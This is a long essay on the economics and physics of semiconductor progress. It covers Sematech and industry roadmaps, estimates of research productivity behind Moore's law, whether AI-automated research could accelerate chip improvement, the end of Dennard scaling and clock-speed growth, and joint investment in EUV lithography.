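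This sequence suggests that the published roadmap mattered less than the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy implies. Manufacturers had already begun to speed up when the 1997 edition adopted the faster pace. Sematech's plan came before the speedup, so planning may still have started it. But by then Korean firms were major producers and Taiwanese firms were growing fast, so American companies had good reason to hurry even without a plan.

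The 130-nanometre node is more informative because competition favoured an earlier date than the roadmap's. In the coordination game, a published date affects what firms do only if it changes what they expect of one another. A company that believes its rivals and suppliers will be ready in two years gains nothing by waiting for three, even if the roadmap allows three. The episode suggests that by 2001 firms paid more attention to one another's progress than to the official date.

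Flamm also worked out how much the faster cycle should have reduced costs. He kept his identity for the cost per component (processing cost per area × chip area ÷ components per chip) and the assumptions behind the 21 percent figure: a constant processing cost per area of good silicon, and four times the components on twice the area at each node. Better design can reduce the growth in area, so he multiplies it by a factor K, which is 1 if design contributes nothing. At each node, the cost per component is then multiplied by

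2K ÷ 4 = K ÷ 2

If a node takes T years, cost falls each year by a fraction 1 − (K/2)^(1/T). With K = 1, shortening the cycle from three years to two raises the annual fall from 21 to 29 percent.

DRAM designers did better than this. From the late 1980s they built memory cells in three dimensions, and extra layers of wiring allowed tighter packing. On average, DRAM chip area grew only about 1.4-fold per generation, so K was about 0.7 and the cost per component fell to 35 percent of its previous level at each node.

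| Growth in chip area per node | Annual fall in cost, three-year nodes | Annual fall in cost, two-year nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles (K = 1) | 21% | 29% |
| Grows 1.4-fold (K = 0.7) | 30% | 41% |
| Stays the same (K = 0.5) | 37% | 50% |

The 30 percent figure agrees with the record for 1974 to 1995, when quality-adjusted DRAM prices fell at about that rate. The agreement is not entirely independent, because Flamm used DRAM chips to estimate K, but the price index contains no information about chip area or node dates. His assumption of constant processing costs is less secure. One estimate he cites has the cost per square centimetre of processed wafer rising 5.5 percent a year from 1983 to 1998, and he relies on improving yields to offset this. If yields had not improved, the 41 percent fall would be about 38 percent.

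Recorded prices fell much faster than any of these rates. DRAM prices fell by 64 percent a year between late 1995 and late 1998, and Intel's microprocessor prices fell by almost 62 percent a year between late 1995 and late 1999. At Flamm's three-year pace with design savings, memory that cost a dollar would cost 35 cents after three years. It would cost 21 cents at the two-year pace and less than 5 cents at the recorded rate. In proportional terms, the faster node cycle accounts for only about a quarter of the acceleration in DRAM prices. Flamm attributes the rest to temporary causes such as swings in demand, tougher competition, shorter product lives and the move of some products to more advanced manufacturing.

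Even if planning fully explains the two-year cycle, it doesn't explain most of the price collapse of the late 1990s. A speed-up from 30 to 41 percent a year would still be a large achievement if it lasted.

### Did Sematech change what its members spent?

In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) tried to measure the effect of joint planning on individual firms by comparing the research spending of Sematech's members with that of other American semiconductor companies. They tested two hypotheses. The first was that members used the consortium to commit themselves to research that also benefits other firms, and that each firm would otherwise leave to someone else. This would raise members' spending by at most about 1 percent of sales, the usual membership fee. The second was that members shared the results of research that each would otherwise have done separately, which would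 lower their spending.

Their sample contained 71 companies, including 6 of Sematech's 14 members, and 689 annual observations from 1970 to 1993. They related each company's annual research spending, as a share of sales, to its Sematech membership and its share the previous year. They also allowed for the company's age, lasting differences between companies, and changes that affected all companies in a given year.

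Membership was associated with a reduction in research spending of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales, compared with what members would otherwise have spent. Irwin and Klenow applied a typical figure of 1.4 points to members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion and estimated the reduction at about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the research spending of all the firms in the sample. Members' average research spending rose after 1987, from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales, but that of non-members rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent.

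Irwin and Klenow concluded that sharing was the better explanation. If so, joint research made progress cheaper, but we can infer little from this about whether progress was faster. Their estimates for labour productivity, which are more relevant to speed, ranged from about zero to 6 percentage points of extra growth a year, with standard errors of about 4 to 5 points. Irwin and Klenow called these results uninformative.

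Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data but could not reproduce many of the results. They found that the published table had switched the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. After correcting this, they still estimated a reduction of 1.53 points when they weighted companies by assets. When they weighted companies equally, the effect was −0.01 points, not the published −1.04. The two figures share the same digits and the same standard error, so this part of the dispute is over a misplaced decimal point. Flamm and Wang's equally weighted estimates for smaller groups of chip makers, between −0.7 and +0.1, fit the value near zero better.

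The comparison group was also a poor match. All six members were broad-based chip manufacturers, but the sample contained only five other companies of that kind. Eleven companies made only simple devices such as single transistors, ten designed chips but did not manufacture them, and twelve were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but the estimates remained unstable and many of the errors grew. They thought, without much confidence, that the data pointed to a modest reduction in members' spending.

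They also doubted that spending could be used to tell what the consortium did. Suppose two firms each have a profitable idea but can't afford the preliminary research it requires. If they split the cost, both ideas may become worth pursuing, and total spending rises even though the firms only shared results. Spending can also fall while useful research stays the same, when one joint project replaces several identical ones.

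### The missing comparison

Irwin and Klenow acknowledged that their method detects only differences between Sematech members and non-members. This is a more basic limit, which better data would not remove. If Sematech had helped both groups equally, the estimated effect would be zero, however large the benefit.

Non-members very probably benefited. At first, suppliers had to wait a year before selling them equipment developed with Sematech's help, but the consortium suspended this rule in 1991. *Sematech*, a companion article by Irwin and Klenow (1996), reports their earlier finding that most production knowledge stays inside the firm that gains it but a significant share spreads to others. The free roadmap spread even more widely.

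Isolating the effect of planning would require a second chip industry with the same kind of transistor and equally strong competition but no common schedule. None exists, because the leading firms everywhere buy from many of the same suppliers and watch the same rivals. Comparing periods is not much better. The slower fall in DRAM prices after 1985 coincided with the arrival of Sematech and the first national roadmap, but also with trade disputes and swings in demand. Another technology with a roadmap would be a fair comparison only if its basic device were as easy to shrink as the MOSFET.

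Flamm concedes that it may be impossible to determine how much of the faster cycle came from actual coordination and how much from the announcement of new targets. Flamm and Wang point out that Sematech's members paid more after federal subsidies ended in 1996 than they had before. They evidently thought the joint work was worth its cost, but a firm would pay as readily for research that saved it money as for research that sped up the whole industry.

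## How much more effort does each doubling take?

Chip makers had to do more and more research to keep up the pace of Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Critics dispute the size of the increase and what it means, but few doubt that the research effort needed has grown.

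### Counting the researchers

The estimate uses research productivity, which is a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort spent on it. In a 2017 working paper with the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues treated the growth rate of chips as constant, at one doubling every two years since 1971. They call this growth in density, but they count transistors per processor, which also rises when chips get larger. A doubling every two years is growth of 41 percent a year, or 35 percent if growth compounds continuously, as it does in their model.

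The study measures effort as chip firms' research spending divided by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If firms spend $10 million in a year when that average is $50,000, their effort equals 200 researchers. If spending and income both double, effort stays the same. Research budgets also cover equipment and materials, so the result is the number of people the whole budget could have hired, not the number who worked in the laboratories.

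The data cover 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment from around the world. Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba also researched other things, so Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of their research concerned semiconductors. By this estimate, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8 percent a year. Since chips improved no faster than before, research productivity fell at the same rate, halving about every ten years. There were 21 or 22 doublings in those 43 years, so each one took about 14 percent more researchers than the one before.

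The result depends on whose research one includes:

| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | −6.8% |
| Only the semiconductor share of each firm's research | 8-fold | −4.8% |
| The same, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of other chips | 11-fold | −5.6% |
| All research by chip firms, with less weight on the same companies | 26-fold | −7.6% |
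| Intel only | 347-fold | −13.6% |
| Intel and AMD | 352-fold | −13.6% |

The last two rows are weak evidence about the difficulty of research. Intel was three years old in 1971 and accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending, so most of the increase came from Intel growing into a large company.

### What happens if effort stops growing

Bloom and colleagues describe the relation between effort and progress with an equation from the theory of economic growth:

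growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

Here A is the number of transistors on a chip, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as chips improve. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep A growing by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that same number of researchers adds the same number of transistors every year, so the percentage growth shrinks.

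For the number of transistors (A) to keep growing at a constant rate, effort (S) must rise as fast as A^β, which means growing at β times the growth rate of A. With effort growing by 6.8 percent a year and transistors by 35 percent, β is 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.19.

Suppose that effort then stops growing. The number of transistors still rises, but each increase makes the next one a little harder. If the growth rate starts at g, after t years it is

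g ÷ (1 + β × g × t)

Since β × g is 0.068, the growth rate halves after 1 ÷ 0.068 years, or about 15 years. A doubling then takes four years instead of two. Over those 15 years the number of transistors rises about 35-fold, compared with about 170-fold on the old trend. The growth rate falls to a quarter of its original value after about 44 years.

So in this model, a freeze on research would slow Moore's law without ending it. The calculation leaves out physical limits, and it treats α as fixed even though a freeze might disrupt the coordination between chip makers and their suppliers. Because effort rose so much after 1971, there is little direct evidence of what a freeze would do.

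A β of 0.19 is unusually low. Bloom and colleagues estimate 3.4 for the American economy as a whole and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy because chip research expanded so quickly, which they suggest happened because better chips were useful in so many other industries. Research productivity can therefore fall steeply even in a field where extra research produces unusually large gains.

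### Is exponential growth the right yardstick?

DeLong (2017) wrote *Must-Read*, a short comment on an early draft that put the increase in researchers at 25-fold. He thought it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. By his count, chips had become 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and he was not surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million took 25 times as many researchers as going from one to two.

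In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) calculate that the number of transistors on a chip was rising 1.16 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971. Researchers had therefore become about 64,000 times as productive if each new idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but only one-eighteenth as productive if each adds a fixed percentage. The transistor counts are consistent with both assumptions. Guzey and colleagues also point out that once the growth rate is taken as constant, measured research productivity depends only on the number of researchers.

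In a reply that Guzey and colleagues printed with their essay, the four economists said that ideas have no natural unit and that they had chosen exponential growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards. They had already conceded in their working paper that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title.

*Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, gives another reason to expect exponential growth from constant effort. Researchers today have faster computers and more knowledge to draw on than researchers in 1971, so the same number of people should achieve more each year. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, these improvements would be enough to keep percentage growth constant, but the evidence on chips suggests they were not.

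The equation with β leaves less room for disagreement. If each idea adds a fixed percentage, β is 0, and if each adds a fixed number of transistors, β is 1. With a β of 1, effort would have had to grow as fast as the transistor count, about three million-fold by 2014, but it grew only 18-fold. Each researcher was therefore adding vastly more transistors than a predecessor in 1971, as DeLong and Guzey's group say, but not quite enough to keep the percentage from falling. That fall matters for working out how much effort it takes to sustain an exponential trend, however one defines an idea.

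### Which research counts?

The direction of the trend is more certain than the figure of 18, which Guzey and colleagues reduce in four steps. Counting only semiconductor research lowers it to 8, as Bloom and colleagues had already found. Guzey's group then assumes that half of this research now serves other purposes, such as solar cells and sensors, which lowers it to 4. If talented people have also moved into software, so that the average chip researcher has a quarter as many ideas, the increase disappears. If ageing, bureaucratic companies also make their researchers half as effective, doubling the number of transistors has become easier.

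The last three steps are assumptions chosen to show how fragile the estimate is. Guzey and colleagues consider it implausible that the required number of researchers stayed constant. The assumptions about talent and bureaucracy also address why progress became more expensive, rather than how much more expensive it became. A chip maker that has to hire four engineers to replace one brilliant one still pays more in wages.

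Bloom and colleagues argue that dividing by pay already corrects for talent, because weaker researchers earn less and so add less to the total. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies much less than ability. For example, Steve Wozniak earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, the year he co-founded Apple, when the average man with a four-year degree earned $20,516.

Chip research has taken on other goals, such as saving power, which could account for part of the increase in effort. But What's New Under the Sun calculates that for this to explain the whole increase, the share of research devoted to packing in more transistors would have had to fall from 100 percent to about 5 percent, which seems too large a drop.

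A review on the blog Nintil reworked the published data because Intel dominated recent spending, so the apparent fall in productivity might partly reflect Intel's own problems. To separate manufacturing from design, the review used combined research spending by the foundry TSMC and the equipment suppliers, which rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015. Graduate pay in the United States nearly doubled over that period, so effort rose about eightfold, although American salaries may not be a good guide to engineers' pay in Taiwan. Adjusting for consumer prices instead also gives about eightfold on Nintil's figures, but nearly tenfold using the 55.5 percent inflation the review cites.

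Nintil concludes that the finding stands, since an eightfold increase matches the lowest estimate in the original study. But the original study covers 43 years and Nintil's figures cover only 20, so effort at these firms grew more than twice as fast as that estimate, by over 10 percent a year. Some of this faster growth probably reflects TSMC's rise from a small company, as with Intel after 1971. Nintil also suggests that steady progress may always have required exponentially growing research, in which case economists were wrong to expect anything else. Chips would then be less of a special case, but improving them would still take just as much research.

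### Costlier fabs and a larger market

Companies have to pay for factories as well as research to produce a new node. According to Rock's law, named after the Intel investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. The factory cost per transistor can still fall. It halves if the number of transistors per chip quadruples over the same four years and the new factory makes as many chips as the old one. But the owner has to raise twice as much money before selling anything, and then find buyers for four times as many transistors.

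Fab costs have risen more slowly than the rule predicts, at least recently. In 2015 Samsung planned a plant for about $14 billion. If costs had doubled every four years after that, a single fab would have cost about $67 billion in 2024. That year TSMC put the cost of three fabs in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or some $22 billion each. The comparison is rough because plants differ in size and in what they make, but the gap is large.

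Both the fabs and the research depended on a growing market. According to Flamm, the value added by semiconductor manufacturing in the United States (roughly, sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) rose from 0.09 percent of the country's GDP in 1965 to 0.26 percent in 1985 and 0.77 percent in 1997. Over the whole period, the share grew by about 6.7 percent a year. Chip making's share of world GDP probably rose faster, since the United States made most of the world's chips in 1965 but only about a third by the end of the century.

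This growth was enough for chip makers to pay for the extra researchers that Moore's law required without spending a larger fraction of their income on research. If graduate pay rises in line with GDP per person, an industry that spends a constant fraction of its income on research can increase its research effort at least as fast as its share of GDP grows. The share grew at nearly the same rate as the research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured, although their data cover later years and firms from many countries. Better chips also helped the market grow, so the industry's progress partly funded its later research.

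But an industry's share of GDP can't rise forever. At the old rate, semiconductors would have passed 5 percent of American GDP by 2026 and would make up the entire economy by about 2070. Spending on AI has added another large source of demand for chips, but it can only postpone this limit. If research spending eventually grew no faster than the economy, effort would grow about as fast as the workforce. If effort grew 1 percent a year and β stayed at 0.19, transistor counts would in the long run grow about 5 percent a year and double every 13 or 14 years.

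### Could AI systems supply the effort?

Some economists and AI researchers think that AI could remove the limit by doing the research itself. Their estimates mostly concern price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar of hardware can provide, but use nearly the same equation. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has this version:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

Here H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware can perform, I is research spending, and θ and φ correspond to α and β. The new exponent, λ, is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the output of ideas. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring the returns to research, a pooled analysis of many earlier estimates found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind. Bloom and colleagues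 set λ to 1. If λ were 0.75, their 18-fold rise in effort would count as about 9-fold, and research productivity would still have fallen a great deal.

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) express the returns to research as r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research doubles. They estimate that r is about 5 for hardware, based on recent price-performance data. In the model of Bloom and colleagues, steady growth gives an r of 1 ÷ β, which is also about 5. The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates measure different things. Price-performance also improves with production experience, for instance, so research may not account for all of the improvement.

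The value of r matters because AI systems run on chips. If they did the research, better chips would make it possible to run more AI researchers, which could design still better chips. Suppose that AI did all the work and that its research effort doubled whenever price-performance did. With β at 0.19, the next doubling would require 14 percent more effort to arrive in the same time, but twice as much would be available, so it would take only 57 percent as long. A doubling that took two years would be followed by one of 14 months and then one of 8 months. Progress speeds up like this whenever r is above 1. In this example, the equation fits an unlimited number of doublings into less than five years, so something outside it would have to stop the process.

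Davidson and his co-authors adjust their estimate of r several times, and only the starting figure comes from data. They assume that people's thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs to hardware research, which lowers r to about 3. They raise it to about 6 because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI, then lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first. After a further reduction for approaching physical limits, they still expect r to be well above 1. They put the probability that AI-driven chip research would accelerate at very roughly 65 percent, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. They describe the piece, published by the research organisation Forethought, as a rough research note.

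There is some evidence that AI changes how research is done. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) estimated how results depend on inputs in two established uses of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. It found that computing equipment contributed much more than in ordinary research, and concluded that a competitive firm doing research this way would use about five times as much capital relative to labour. More equipment per scientist would make each scientist more productive. This might help chip makers too, but the estimates come from research in deep learning, where experiments run on computers.

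Much chip research involves physical experiments, which more thinking can't replace, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) acknowledge in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. They add that engineers pass on much of their specialised knowledge in person, at companies that don't develop AI, so AI systems have little written data to learn it from. Manufacturers also need many months to bring a new technology into their fabs and produce enough of the new chips to matter. Davidson et al. estimate that, at the rate Nvidia's AI chip revenue had been growing, making as many chips as already existed would take about a year. These delays rule out the 8-month doubling in the example unless AI also shortens them.

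A sudden supply of AI researchers would also have no precedent in the historical record. The industry increased its effort 18-fold over four decades, which left time to train people and open new lines of research. Bloom and colleagues expect more duplicated work when research expands quickly. Thousands of AI systems working in parallel on the same few problems, and waiting for the same test wafers, might add much less than we would predict from the long-run figures.

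Self-sustaining acceleration would also require AI to take over far more of the work than it does now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a feedback loop accelerates depends on the product of the strengths of its links. If a 1 percent improvement in chips raised research effort by only 0.1 percent, an r of 5 would bring the product to 0.5, half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. The paper's rough calculation, which covers AI progress as a whole and not just chips, suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger.

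## Why did clock speed stop rising while transistor counts did not?

For about thirty years, shrinking a transistor made it both cheaper and faster, so density and clock speed rose together until about 2004. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 200 MHz in 1996 to 3.8 GHz in late 2004, but twelve years later they ran at little more than 4 GHz. Over those twelve years, the number of transistors on the largest processors grew more than tenfold. Chip makers had planned for both trends to continue and spent heavily on both.

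### How shrinking kept chips cool

The gate of a MOSFET, its insulated electrode, forms a capacitor with the silicon below, and this capacitor has to charge or discharge at every switch. This takes time, which limits the clock speed, and energy, which turns into heat. The power that switching uses is

power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

where activity is the share of clock cycles in which the transistor switches.

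The rules that Dennard and his colleagues published in 1974 divide every dimension of the transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k. The rest follows step by step:

- Area falls to 1/k², so k² times as many transistors fit on the same silicon.
- Capacitance is proportional to the gate's area divided by the insulator's thickness, so it falls to (1/k²) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k.
- Current is proportional to the capacitance per unit area, which rises by k, times the voltage squared, which falls to 1/k². It therefore falls to 1/k.
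- Delay is capacitance × voltage ÷ current, or (1/k × 1/k) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k, so the clock can run k times as fast.
- Power per transistor falls to 1/k × 1/k² × k = 1/k².
- Power per area is k² transistors at 1/k² of the power each, so it stays the same.

Under Dennard scaling, each node, with a k of about 1.4, gave designers twice as many transistors, each 40 percent faster, without making the chip hotter. After Dennard scaling failed, transistor counts kept growing because chip makers gave up the extra speed. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), counts could not have grown for decades without Dennard scaling, because the chips would eventually have melted. That is true of chips whose transistors all switch faster at every node.

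Chipmakers had never followed the scaling rules exactly. The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), a chapter of that year's industry roadmap, reports that processor clock speeds had doubled with each generation instead of rising 1.4-fold, while voltage had fallen only to 0.85 of its previous value instead of 0.7. Khan explains that the higher voltage made processors faster but also increased their power use. The table calculates the extra power for one node.

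| Change at one node (k = 1.4) | Dennard's rules | Practice up to 2001 | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage and clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Power per area | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |

Even before voltage stopped falling, processors were on course to double their heat per area at each node. Faster transistors accounted for only a factor of about 1.4 in the doubling of clock speed. Designers obtained the other factor of 1.4 by splitting each instruction into shorter steps, so that a signal passed through fewer transistors in each clock cycle. A cycle lasted 32 times the delay through one standard inverter at the 180-nanometre node and 26 times at 130 nanometres. The ITRS put the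 practical minimum at about 16, roughly what a processor needs to read its nearest memory or add two 64-bit numbers, so shortening the steps further could raise clock speed by a factor of only about 1.6.

### Why voltage stopped falling

Lowering a transistor's supply voltage either slows it down or makes it leak more current. Its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold, the gate voltage below which the transistor is off, so it slows down unless the threshold is lowered too. But a little current leaks through even when the transistor is off, because some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get across. Lowering the threshold lets many more of them through. At room temperature, a MOSFET needs at least 60 millivolts of gate voltage to change this current tenfold, so lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts can raise leakage by up to ten times.

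According to *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), a lecture by the chair of the roadmap's design group, the supply voltage of high-performance processors was to fall from 1.2 to 0.7 volts between 2001 and 2007, and the threshold voltage from 0.19 to 0.05 volts. Leakage would rise about a hundredfold. The roadmap also planned a processor with 1.1 billion transistors for 2007. If each transistor were 0.2 micrometres wide and half were off at any moment, the chip would leak about 110 amperes and use 77 watts even when it was doing no computation.

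Designers could avoid much of this leakage by using the leakiest transistors only where speed mattered most. The same plan included a transistor for battery-powered devices, with a threshold of 0.51 volts in 2001. It leaked a ten-thousandth as much as the processor version but took almost three times as long to switch.

Processor supply voltages eventually settled at around one volt. At a fixed voltage, increasing clock speed by a factor of 1.4 at each node doubles the heat per unit area. The ITRS projected that, even by 2016, affordable air cooling would handle only about 50 watts per square centimetre.

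### What the roadmaps projected and what companies built

Forecasters had good reason to expect high clock speeds, since their earlier forecasts had been too low. In 1989 Intel had predicted 150 MHz for 1996, but chips reached 200 MHz. Yu (1996), who ran Intel's microprocessor business, raised the forecast for 2000 from 250 to 900 MHz and added one of 4 GHz for 2006. A couple of years later, in an article from AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, he predicted 10 GHz by 2011. The industry was still on schedule in 2001. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) reported that chip makers were reaching the 2.1 GHz that the roadmap's 1999 edition had set for that year.

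The next edition, *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), projected that clock speed would double about every three years until 2010 and every five years after that. Khan cites a steeper projection from 2003.

| Projection | For the year | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| Yu, 1996 | 2006 | 4 GHz |
| 2001 roadmap | 2007 | 6.7 GHz |
| 2001 roadmap | 2010 | 11.5 GHz |
| Yu, late 1990s | 2011 | 10 GHz |
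| 2001 roadmap | 2016 | 28.8 GHz |
| 2003 roadmap | 2018 | 53.2 GHz |

Intel's desktop processors stayed below 4 GHz until after 2011, and in 2018 the fastest reached 5 GHz in short bursts. The 2001 projection for 2016 was about seven times too high, and the 2003 projection for 2018 was more than ten times too high. Yu's figure for 2006 was nearly right, but only because clock speeds stopped rising just as the trend reached it.

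Khan's comparison of the roadmaps with actual processors shows that chip area also levelled off much earlier than planned. The 1992 roadmap table, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), projected that logic chips would grow from 250 to 1,250 square millimetres by 2007. The 2001 edition kept server processors at 310 square millimetres, partly because a bigger chip would have produced more heat than its package could remove.

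Projections of transistor counts were much more accurate than those of clock speed. For 2016, the 2001 roadmap projected up to 16.3 billion transistors on the largest application-specific chips, with an area of 572 square millimetres. Nvidia's P100 graphics processor, announced that year, had 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres. The projection for server processors was less accurate. The roadmap projected 8.8 billion transistors on 310 square millimetres, whereas Intel's 22-core Xeon of 2016 had about 7.2 billion on roughly 456 square millimetres.

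The forecasters behind the clock schedule knew it would be hard to meet. *System Drivers* calculated that processors built on existing designs would exceed their power limits more than 20-fold by 2016, and Kahng said in a talk that the "speed knob" was running out. In his scenario without design innovation, clock speed would double only every six years from 2005. Even that was too optimistic, since it implied a rise from 3.8 GHz in 2004 to about 15 GHz by 2016.

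The roadmap's figures were requirements as well as forecasts, a tension that Kahng acknowledged. This helps explain why the same edition contained both the schedule and the warning. The planners had used past clock speeds to set a required switching speed for future transistors, which was to keep rising by 17 percent a year. According to ITRS, this requirement led to such leaky transistors and such thin insulators. The planners therefore made the heat problem worse by trying to stay on the trend.

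### More cores, idle circuits and new materials

In mid-2004 Intel cancelled upgrades to its single-core desktop processors and turned to chips with several cores, each of which is a complete processor. The 2001 roadmap had already assumed such chips. One reason was Pollack's rule, the observation that a new processor design takes two to three times the area of the old one on the same manufacturing process but is only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Two copies of the old design can do twice the work in a similar area if the work can be divided between them.

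More cores can also save power. Two cores at half the clock speed and half the voltage do as much work as one core at full speed, and use 2 × ½² × ½, or a quarter, of the power. The saving comes entirely from the lower voltage, because at the original voltage the two slower cores use as much power as the single fast one. The limit on lowering voltage therefore also reduced the benefit of adding cores, the best substitute for a faster clock.

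Software was another obstacle. An article from MicroDesign Resources (1993) had argued that programs contained too little work that could run in parallel, and that faster transistors would have to provide most of the decade's gains. Amdahl's law shows why this matters. If a share p of a program can be spread over n cores, the program runs

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

times as fast. With p at 90 percent, eight cores make it 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast. Khan adds that rewriting programs for many cores is expensive and that few programmers can do it well.

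Even at a constant clock speed, extra transistors add heat. The last column of the first table shows power per area rising 1.4-fold at each node if voltage and clock stay fixed. To keep power per area constant, the share of transistors that switch at any moment has to fall by almost 30 percent per node, which leaves about a quarter of the original share after four nodes. Engineers call the idle part of a chip dark silicon. Designers cut the power to blocks that aren't in use and devote much of the area to memory, where few cells switch at once.

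Manufacturers meanwhile changed the transistor itself. They strained the silicon crystal so that electrons moved through it more easily. They replaced the gate insulator with a material that could be thicker for the same electrical effect, so less current tunnelled through it. Later they raised the channel into a fin with the gate on three sides, and this design, the FinFET, switches off more completely. The industry called these changes "equivalent scaling" because they were meant to replace the gains that shrinking alone no longer gave. Mark Bohr of Intel, whom Rambus quotes, accepted that Dennard's rules were no longer enough but took such inventions as evidence that scaling would continue. He was right about density, and the inventions also made transistors faster and less leaky. But none of them removed the 60-millivolt limit, which comes from the temperature of the electrons and applies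 to the FinFET as well.

### What money could and could not buy

The 2001 roadmap had "red bricks", targets with no known solution, for both density and speed. Kahng also defined a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars in research, which was a fair description of the density targets. If an insulator leaked or a light source was too coarse, researchers could look for another one, and chip makers paid for the search. Khan notes that chip makers spent a considerably larger share of their sales on research through the 2000s than in earlier decades.

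The same spending could do much less to raise clock speed. A faster clock needed either a lower voltage, which the physics of the MOSFET ruled out, or more heat. Buyers can pay for more cooling, and hobbyists using liquid nitrogen have run processors at over 8 GHz. But such cooling roughly doubles the speed once, at a cost few customers would accept, whereas the roadmap needed a doubling every few years. Escaping the limit would take a different kind of switch. Shalf (2020), in *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law*, cites a survey he co-wrote for the White House science office that found many candidates but no obvious replacement working in a laboratory. New transistor designs have also taken about ten years to get from the laboratory into production.

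Clock speed is arguably the wrong measure, since users care about how much work a computer gets done. The ITRS had predicted in 2001 that marketing would shift from frequency to "throughput" or "utility". Performance kept improving through more cores, better designs and specialised processors. General-purpose processors spend much of their energy fetching instructions and moving data, and the same roadmap estimated that circuits built for a single task could do up to 10,000 times as many operations per unit of energy. Such chips had rarely been worth designing while ordinary processors improved so fast that a custom chip could lose its lead within a few years. They became more attractive once that improvement slowed. Shalf reports that the number of specialised units on Apple's phone chips grew from about 22 to over 40 in five generations. Anton, a machine built for simulating molecules,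 ran almost 180 times as fast as general supercomputers of its time.

These other routes replaced only part of what was lost. Khan finds that whole systems no longer improved at their historical rate, even though transistors got better. Shalf considers the gain from graphics processors a one-time jump rather than a new exponential trend. AI chips have kept getting faster since he wrote, however, partly by using less precise arithmetic. Specialisation also spreads the benefits less evenly. A faster clock sped up nearly every program unmodified, but a specialised system costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and helps only the tasks it was designed for. Shalf cites a warning by the economists Thompson and Spanuth that large markets such as AI will be able to pay for their own chips, while everyone else's computing improves more slowly.

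## When did joint investment deliver the next step, and when did it fail?

In July 2012 Intel promised the lithography company ASML €829 million for research on two technologies. A third of the money was for EUV lithography, which reached volume production in 2019. The rest was for machines to handle 450-millimetre wafers, which the industry gave up on in 2016. No physical law prevented the move to larger wafers, whereas physics had stalled clock speed. Another project, the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, spent far less looking for a successor to the silicon transistor and did not find one.

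| | EUV lithography | 450 mm wafers | Nanoelectronics Research Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main payers | Chip makers, ASML, governments | Five chip makers, equipment suppliers, New York State | Chip makers, federal agencies, several American states |
| Some of the funding | $250 million for US laboratories from 1997; about €0.9 billion from ASML's customers for 2013–17 | About $825 million from the consortium and suppliers; $200 million from New York; about €0.5 billion for ASML | About $1 million a year from each firm; $2.75 million a year from one federal agency |
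| Target | Machines ready for fabs in 2004 | Volume production by 2018 | A new device by 2020 |
| Result | First products in 2019 | Work stopped at the end of 2016 | No replacement |

### What an EUV machine has to do

Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer lines. In 1997 the best lithography machines used ultraviolet light of 248 nanometres, whereas EUV uses 13.5. But air and glass absorb light at that wavelength, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum, with mirrors instead of lenses. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Decades of innovation*, a laser typically hits a droplet of tin and turns it into plasma, which gives off the light. A reflective mask adds the circuit pattern, and mirrors focus it onto the wafer.

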